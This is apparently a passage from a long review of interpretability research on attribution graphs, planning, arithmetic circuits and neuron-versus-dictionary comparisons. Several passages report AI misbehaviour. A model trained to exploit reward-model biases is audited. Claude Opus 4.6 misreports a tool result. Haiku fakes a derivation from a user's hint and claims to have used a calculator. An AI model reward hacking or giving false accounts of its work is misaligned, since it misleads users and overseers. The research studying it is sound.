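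A better test is whether the features carry over to a similar prompt. When the experimenter swapped one entity for another, such as by changing Dallas to Oakland, about 64% of the features transferred. The overlap was 80% to 92% in early layers and 0% to 50% in late layers. Low overlap in late layers isn't necessarily a failure, since a "say Austin" feature should be inactive when the answer is Sacramento. To show that a group holds across prompts, one would have to find its counterpart on the new prompt and check that intervening on it has the corresponding effect. The pipeline's evaluation included no interventions. The pipeline produced no valid groups for a French prompt until the experimenter added French probes.

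*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the entire grouping task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model first clusters the 50 most influential features, then assigns the others in batches of 50, and finally refines the groups. Its instructions tell it to separate features for a concept from features that promote or suppress the corresponding word, to name groups in fewer than five everyday words, and to leave weak or noisy features ungrouped.

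Those rules resemble what a careful person would do, but the instructions also call for a cohesive graph that brings out the prompt's main intent and meaning. A model that follows them may leave an unexpected mechanism ungrouped because it doesn't fit the apparent meaning. Grammatical features are left ungrouped by default, unless grammar is central to the prompt. Anyone looking for unexpected mechanisms should therefore read the ungrouped features too.

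### Predicting reasoning errors from the shape of a graph

A graph can also be useful without anyone reading it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether statistics of attribution graphs can be used to detect a model's mistakes. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and labelled each step as correct or incorrect. They trained a transcoder for each layer, built a graph for each step, and pruned each graph to keep about 80% of its influence.

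Each graph then became a list of numbers. Some summarised the whole graph, such as the number of features left after pruning and the model's uncertainty about the next token. Others gave the average, maximum and spread of the features' activations and influences, or counted the features in each layer. The rest described the graph's structure, such as how densely connected it was. A standard classifier made of gradient-boosted decision trees learned to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong.

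The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. In percent, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Test problems | Best other method | Graph classifier, same task | Trained on all three tasks | Trained on one other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 65.2 | 45.8 or 61.6 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 55.1 or 69.6 |
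| GSM8K (school maths in words) | 62.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 44.4 or 57.0 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, especially in arithmetic. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, the classifier would have to flag 37% of the correct steps, while the best alternative would have to flag 63%. On GSM8K the classifier would have to flag 80% of the correct steps, which is too many for it to be useful as an alarm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it also takes too much computation for routine use.

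A classifier trained on only one other task did worse than the best existing method in five of six cases, and twice it did worse than guessing. The statistics therefore don't capture a general sign of faulty reasoning. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but that requires labelled errors from each task.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the graph's structure. When Zhao and colleagues left out the structural statistics, AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 92.5 to 90.9. Without the statistics on activation and influence, it fell to 88.3. Activation can be computed without a graph, though influence can't, so part of the signal might be available from the transcoders alone. The trained baselines also look weak. Probes on the average activations of each step scored about 54 on arithmetic, barely better than guessing, and most of the other methods were not trained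 on these errors.

Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier to find an error that they could fix. When asked to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and an unusually active feature in the last layer was associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. In the multiplication case, a person had to recognise what the feature meant and know that multiplying was wrong at that point, because the classifier's score alone did not provide this information.

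## Rhymes and other mechanisms read from attribution graphs

A language model outputs one token at a time, but a rhyme restricts how a line can end before the line has begun. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as the first line of a couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph supported the explanation that the model picks "rabbit" first and then writes a line that leads up to it. They had expected the model to write most of the line freely and find a rhyme at the last word.

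### "Rabbit" at the line break

In the graph for the final "rabbit", features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active at the line break, before Haiku writes the second line, and they feed "say rabbit" features at the end of that line. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, so the choice of the last word seems to influence the words before it.

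Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. They suppressed both word features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break. They added "green" at the other tokens too, so the lack of an effect there can't just mean that there was nothing to suppress. Changing the features for the rhyming sound also shifted the probabilities of the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". When they let it rewrite the whole line, the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending.

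They then injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

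The 70% measures how well an injected feature controls a line, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, Haiku may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words. The interventions confirm that features at the line break can determine the last word and shape the words before it. The evidence for the role of the comparison features is weaker, because the test changed the "rabbit" features and not the comparison features.

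### A stricter definition of planning

Finding a future word in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model plans. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no plan. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two causal conditions:

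1. **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output that word or concept at some point after the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** it causes the model to output a context in which the word or concept fits.

Suppose a model has an "Austin" representation at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas", and ablating that representation stops the model from later writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is" before "Austin", which is unlikely, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

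Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both conditions. A newer result on the same couplet comes only from reading the activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an activation oracle, a copy of the model that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words. Given an activation from the line break, the oracle predicted a punchline about a rabbit, but the carrot in the first line might have been enough to produce that prediction.

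### One word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. Their simplest tasks require a model to choose a small function word that agrees with a word it has not yet written:

| Prompt | Choice | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | a / an | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is / are | is | 1 |
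| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el / la (Spanish) | el | pulpo (octopus) |

In the 14B model's graph for the first prompt, "accountant" features activate features that promote the start of that word, and these activate features that promote "an".

All five models gave "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14B model did as well with "an". The two smallest always gave "a", and the other two were in between. On the is/are task, the smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty isn't always in finding the planned word.

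Some models that are too small to plan reliably still have planning features. The 4B and 8B models have them, but far fewer were active when these models got "an" wrong than when they got it right. In the two smallest models, planning features were rarely active.

To test the features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero on examples that a model got right and multiplied them by five on examples it got wrong. Zeroing them made the correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on "a", the models' default choice. Boosting random features didn't help, though zeroing them occasionally did harm.

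To test whether an "accountant" feature raises the logit for "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped, so most of the effect must go through later features, such as those that promote "an".

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less plausible as a unit. Their results for Spanish were weaker. The features there responded to the planned word in English. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the English word doesn't determine the choice between "el" and "la".

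### Qwen-3's couplets

To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only the vowel. But its graphs show a different mechanism from Haiku's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Partway through, features that detect that a line of poetry is about to end made the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring the "-ayed" sound forward.

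One test for forward planning is to multiply the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and add another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their normal strength. After this intervention, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is moderately successful given that the 14B model normally rhymes only 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the line the model wrote under steering and its original line, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line. It reached the rhyme about equally often from either line. Steering had changed the words in the line but had not made them lead up to the rhyme any better.

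This doesn't necessarily mean that Haiku plans and Qwen-3 doesn't. Many words end in "-ayed", so a line needs less preparation for that sound than for the word "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number, which would weaken the steering. Nobody has run their lead-up test on Haiku's lines, and Haiku's 70% success rate counts only final words.

Only a small minority of the 14B model's couplets involved features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered with such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that suited the word, but the results were sensitive to the steering strength. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14B model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

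### Addition along two paths

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation had the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

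The causal test used an academic citation. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can calculate that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active here. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

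This confirms the exact path in a text that doesn't look like an arithmetic problem. The swap doesn't test the approximate path. It also doesn't show how Haiku detects that a citation calls for addition, a question Lindsey and colleagues leave for future work.

### Declining unless the name is familiar

Haiku replies with an apology that it has no definitive record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. It answers "Basketball" when asked the same about Michael Jordan. In the graphs, features for the chat format directly activate "can't answer" features, so Haiku declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.

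Lindsey and colleagues tested the inhibition in both directions. Activating the "known" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and the other interventions needed much stronger activations than normal. The evidence for the inhibition is good, but the graph probably leaves out other parts of the mechanism.

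The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Recognising a name can apparently turn off the default refusal even if Haiku doesn't know the answer.

### Working backwards from a hint

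Another prompt asks Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user claims to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it writes a solution that gives the cosine as about 0.8. In the graph, the user's 4 and the 5 from the multiplication step activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which promotes the digit 8. Haiku has worked backward from the user's answer to 0.8 and presented it as the result of a calculation.

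The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 doesn't look suspicious by itself. Lindsey and colleagues had two better tests. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's written solution consistently ended at the new one. On a comparison problem that Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64, a different hint did not change the final answer.

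Changing the hint shows that Haiku's solution depends on it, and this test is especially convincing because it needs no dictionary or replacement model. The feature interventions support the account of how the hint affects the solution. Neither experiment explains why Haiku uses the hint, which depends on attention patterns that are held fixed in the graph. When there was no hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the graph is incomplete, so this doesn't rule one out.

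### Character counts on a curve

In all these cases, the researchers could interpret individual features and treat them as steps. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a case where single features were a poor unit of analysis. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters per line, Haiku has written 42, and the next word is "aluminum" with a full stop. That takes ten characters, including the space, so Haiku should start a new line.

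The attribution graph suggests that features for the current character count and the line width activate features for the space remaining, which combine with features for the next word to predict a line break. On this prompt, two count features are active at the last word, one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 characters and the other to about 45 to 65.

Over many texts, Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features with overlapping ranges, though this graph alone might suggest two separate detectors. They also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features mark positions along this curve, and the relative activations of neighbouring features show where the count lies between them.

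Interventions on the six-dimensional space confirmed that Haiku uses it. Removing these six dimensions greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

A curve allows a comparison that a single number would not. As a simplification, suppose the curve is a circle, with a count of *n* characters at the angle *cn*, where *c* is a small constant. The line width *w* lies on a similar circle. An attention head can rotate one circle by a fixed angle *cδ* before taking the dot product, so its attention score is

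$$\text{score} = \cos\big(c\,(w - n - \delta)\big)$$

The score is highest when *δ* characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored *n* and *w* as plain numbers, their product would keep growing as the line got longer. A head with *δ* = 5 gives the same score for 2 characters remaining as for 8. Haiku has several of these heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes the distances.

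Gurnee and colleagues say that dictionary features impose a "complexity tax" here, because they break one curve into many pieces with many interactions. But the features also helped them find the curve. They had first tried patching and probes without a graph, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They could describe the curve geometrically because they knew which variable to measure. This would be harder for a concept that is difficult to put on a scale.

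A follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it handles line breaks. It also compared position-tracking features with their automatic labels and found ways the labels go wrong.

### Attribution graphs in audits

A developer could use these graphs to check whether a model has undisclosed reasons for its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. The model had learned to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a bias towards poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself.

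Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active on all 100 of their short chat prompts. On the same texts without the chat format, it was active only once. Suppressing it and related features had large effects:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
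| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

In the graph for a third behaviour, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient, the bias features played only a small role. Most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features, probably because the model had been rewarded directly for this habit. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the intervention alone would have made them look like the main cause.

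These tests confirm that the bias features influence the behaviour. They don't show that a graph would expose a goal nobody knew about, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem this way would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

In 2026, Anthropic used attribution graphs in its assessment of its publicly released model Claude Opus 4.6. One investigation concerned a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24, but for which training wrongly rewarded 48. Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out 24, wrote 48, and then wrote that 48 was a mistake. Anthropic traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer. Anthropic reports no intervention on this feature, but the faulty reward independently supports this explanation.

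The other case looked more like deception. A tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to mislead. The graph had two competing paths, one from an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output and the other from an "ends in 91" feature at the original question. Opus 4.6 had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool, and it reported this earlier result instead of the tool's output. Anthropic concludes that the false report came from attending to the wrong place, not from an intention to deceive.

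The model seems to have detected the discrepancy afterwards. Features for deception and mistakes were active on the tokens after "491", and the activation oracle described the response as deceptive. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, the output included questions such as "are you sure?".

Anthropic bases its more benign explanation on reading the graph, since it reports no intervention here either. The explanation could be tested directly by suppressing the "ends in 91" feature at the question and checking whether Opus 4.6 then reports 492.

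## The same tests with neurons: are dictionary features the better unit?

A dictionary takes compute to train, leaves an error term, and may reproduce a layer's output by a method the layer doesn't use. Researchers have accepted these drawbacks because they expected a model's own neurons to be harder to interpret and circuits built from them to be much larger. Two papers from 2026 compared features with neurons again, using better-chosen neurons, and found that features had much less of an advantage.

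### The original evidence for features

Marks and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the interpretability of random features, random neurons, features from their circuits, and neurons from circuits found by the same method. The crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. They also rated features from the circuits, which are the ones that matter to a behaviour, as more interpretable than random features. This is useful because people can learn from a circuit only if they can interpret its features.

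Feature circuits were also smaller than neuron circuits. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 feature nodes explained more of the performance than 1,500 neurons did. In the biography experiment, ablating neurons worked badly.

These comparisons all used coordinates of layer outputs and of the residual stream, because Marks and colleagues had SAEs there. There was little reason to expect such coordinates to be meaningful, so their poor results are weak evidence about the MLPs' hidden neurons, each of which has its own nonlinearity.

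### Attention heads

Circuits of attention heads don't require a dictionary either. Marks and colleagues object that heads, like whole MLP layers, generally do several unrelated jobs and are hard to interpret. Their objection is about interpretability rather than accuracy, since circuits of heads can match the model very closely.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods for finding circuits of heads and MLPs by how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is ideal. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) lists scores for Llama 3.1 on choosing which of two names completes a sentence. A randomly chosen circuit scores 0.74. The best methods that choose individual connections reach 0.01, while the two that keep or drop whole components reach 0.19 and 0.29.

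Heads with several jobs could explain part of this difference, because keeping a whole head also keeps connections that the task doesn't use. But choosing single connections is also more precise, which would help even if every head had only one job. The scores don't compare heads with dictionary features, and a score of 0.01 doesn't show what information the chosen connections carry.

### Hidden neurons in place of layer outputs

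Arora and colleagues reran the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four sentence structures. For each structure, they scored nodes on 300 sentence pairs and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 others. They built separate circuits from attention outputs, MLP outputs, the residual stream and the MLPs' hidden neurons. They compared these with circuits of features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The feature circuits could include error nodes, as in the original test.

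With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The gap could be this large because each hidden neuron adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, which has 4,096 coordinates in this model. Suppose a single neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. A circuit of hidden neurons needs one node for it. If all 4,096 output coordinates contribute equally to the neuron's effect, a circuit of output coordinates needs 2,048 nodes to keep half of that effect.

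The attribution scores fit this explanation. Hidden neurons had more extreme scores, so a few of them could account for more of the total. The highest-scoring hidden neurons were also spread through the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

A circuit of neurons can be small even when most neurons are active. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each of its 32 layers, or nearly 460,000 per token, and most of them have some nonzero value. The circuit can leave most of them out because setting those neurons to their averages hardly changes the model's choice of verb.

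These circuits contain no attention nodes, so the attention layers keep running when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The original feature circuits included attention outputs and the residual stream, so the node counts from the two studies aren't directly comparable. But the new study applies the same test to hidden neurons and MLP-output features.

### Scoring neurons with RelP

Hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features under integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with another attribution method, RelP, which they and Jafari and colleagues developed concurrently. RelP runs the model forward as usual, then treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants in the backward pass:

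| Operation | Formula | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \text{rms}(x)$ | the divisor, rms(*x*) |
| SiLU, the MLP's nonlinear function | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | the factor $\sigma(x)$, which is between 0 and 1 |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | the attention weights, $A_{qk}$ |

For SiLU, RelP replaces the slope of the curve at the current point with the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. At *x* = −1.28, SiLU gives about −0.28, but the curve is flat there, so an ordinary gradient assigns *x* no effect. RelP instead uses σ(−1.28), or about 0.22. Multiplying this by −1.28 gives −0.28, the full output.

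Llama's MLPs need one more rule because they are gated, meaning that each hidden neuron is a product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \quad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

Suppose *g* = 2 and *u* = 3. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the neuron's activation is 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28. With σ held constant, the gradient with respect to *g* is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64, so *g* gets a score of 2 × 2.64 = 5.28. The gradient with respect to *u* is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so *u* also gets a score of 3 × 1.76 = 5.28. The two scores sum to 10.56, twice the neuron's activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product so that the scores add up correctly from layer to layer.

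A node's score is then the difference between its values on the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the metric under these rules:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = (v_{\text{clean}} - v_{\text{patch}})\cdot \nabla_v m\,\big|_{\text{linearised}}$$

Attribution graphs also freeze attention and normalisation, but they replace the MLPs with dictionary features. RelP keeps the MLPs' own neurons, so it has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes. It takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this experiment.

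With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues also applied RelP to the SAEs, so the neurons didn't catch up just because they alone had a better attribution method. RelP slightly improved the circuits of MLP-output features but not those of residual-stream features. The features also had the advantage of error nodes, each of which holds a whole vector.

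In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits of hidden neurons were again much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. But Arora and colleagues describe neurons in these models as competitive with SAE features, a weaker result than in Llama. For Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with four times as many features made little difference to circuit size.

RelP's advantage seems to depend on the kind of component it scores. On the benchmark for heads and MLPs, its average score of 0.08 only matched that of a simple form of attribution patching. A better gradient may matter more for single neurons than for large components.

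### Single sentences, edges and labels

Sentence pairs are easy to write for agreement but not for many other behaviours. Arora and colleagues therefore also scored nodes from single sentences, using zero as the baseline instead of the node's value in a second sentence. Hidden neurons then needed considerably smaller circuits than every other option, including SAE features, and RelP made them smaller still. This method doesn't require paired inputs, but it still requires a clearly defined output measure, which here was the comparison between the singular and plural verbs.

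They also tested edges, starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. The best version of RelP blocked gradients through the MLPs between two neurons, so that each edge measured only a direct effect. Keeping about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness above 0.8. But removing an edge could change the score only if it left a neuron with no incoming or no outgoing edges, because they then removed that neuron. A wrong edge between two well-connected neurons would not affect the score, so this is mostly another test of which neurons to keep.

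Even a small circuit can have nodes that are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". It contains middle-layer neurons for the noun's number at the subject and the following preposition, and late-layer neurons for the verb's number at the last noun. This route is expected, but some neurons are odd. One in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic label for positive activations mentions the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can", and its label for negative activations refers vaguely to objects or concepts. Neither label suggests that the neuron belongs in a circuit for English agreement.

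### The Texas step without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues next looked for the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals, attributed the sum of the five highest logits to hidden neurons, and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons from all the circuits by hand.

The circuit for Dallas had 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, matching the groups in the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number between −4 and 4, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name capitals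 of other states.

Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This intervention used no dictionary, and it is good evidence that the model represents the state before it produces the capital.

The labels are less convincing. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Both may be part of the mechanism, since a neuron for Texas cities could respond to both Dallas and Houston, but someone who didn't already have the Haiku graph might have grouped them differently. The researchers also selected only 23 of the neurons (9%) and didn't measure how much of the answer these explain. Like feature graphs, the diagram omits most of the circuit.

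Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They later developed ADAG, which groups nodes by their inputs and outputs, to address this.

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons can reproduce a transcoder's findings, the transcoder might have learned features that match some of those neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

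Matching a feature with a gated neuron requires a single input direction, but the neuron has two input vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. Suppose a toy neuron reads *g* from the first coordinate and *u* from the second. Its activation is about 8.6 on the input (3, 3), about −8.6 on (3, −3), and 0 on (3, 0). Strong positive activations therefore come from the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. Strong negative ones come from inputs where *u* has the opposite sign, and there the response changes along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, which would help with the layer 19 neuron above, whose positive and negative activations have different meanings.

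They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector is close to one of these input directions and its decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output vector. Two vectors count as close if their cosine similarity is above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. In a space with 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and the best match among 20,000 random directions would rarely exceed 0.1. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster, so the threshold isn't arbitrary.

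Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of what is active. These are the shares in four Gemma 3 transcoders, two thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model size | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

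The larger models also have more neurons, while the dictionary stays the same size, which explains the rise in the middle column.

The claim that neuron features supply over half of late-layer activations holds for only 7 of the 13 transcoders, using a threshold of 0.7 and averaging over the second half of each model. The shares range from 14% to 59%. Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed attribution graphs for nine transcoders. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for eight of these transcoders and about 38% for the one for Llama 3.2 1B. In the first third, the share was never above 33%.

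A neuron feature isn't always an exact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. A neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 strongest in the layer. The transcoder may therefore use the neuron feature for some of the contexts in which the neuron is active and different features for the others.

### Do the remaining features recur?

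A feature that reflects something real in the model should reappear if someone trains the dictionary again from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features with a close match in the other run. These results are for transcoders that keep the 64 strongest features on each token:

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
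|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features recurred at every width, but in the largest dictionary only about 1% of the other features did. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features, so most of the extra features depend on the random start.

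The way these transcoders train explains part of this. Many of the features that don't match neurons stay close to their random initial directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their initial and final encoder vectors. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions, 92% of features in a 256,000-feature dictionary ended up fairly close to a neuron's input direction, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also reached the same loss faster. The reconstruction objective evidently allows many different encoder directions, so whether an encoder matches a neuron can also depend on where training began.

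The claim that only neuron features are stable fits transcoders with a JumpReLU threshold much less well. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred, but only about 13,000 of them were neuron features. Most of the stable features therefore don't match a single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. This matters because many public transcoders use JumpReLU, including the Gemma ones in the table of activation shares.

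### Matching the layer's response to small changes

The second test compared Jacobians, the tables of how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. A transcoder can produce the right output with the wrong Jacobian. In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder learned a special feature for a repeated point whose nonzero coordinates were (1, 1, 1). Such a feature can reproduce the layer's output there exactly. But if its encoder and decoder both point along that direction, changing any one of the three coordinates changes all three outputs, whereas the layer responds to each coordinate separately:

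$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Flattened into vectors, the two tables have a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58. The output is perfect, but a graph built from this feature would wrongly predict the effect of intervening on one coordinate.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone reached about the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In late layers of the six Gemma 3 transcoders tested this way, the same number of strong hidden neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

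Neurons have an advantage in this test because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so keeping the largest activations keeps exact terms of that sum. The test also covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't check whether the remaining features predict the effects of larger interventions. Still, the edges of an attribution graph depend on the same encoder and decoder vectors, so a similarity of 0.3 is a reason to distrust edges through features that match nothing in the MLP.

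An experiment on addition shows why direct interventions are needed too. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. They removed the contributions of different groups:

| Removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
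| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers suspect that these are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, which doesn't support dismissing them as artefacts. They may act as backups, or the remaining computation may withstand losing either group but not both.

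### Replacing the MLPs with a few neurons

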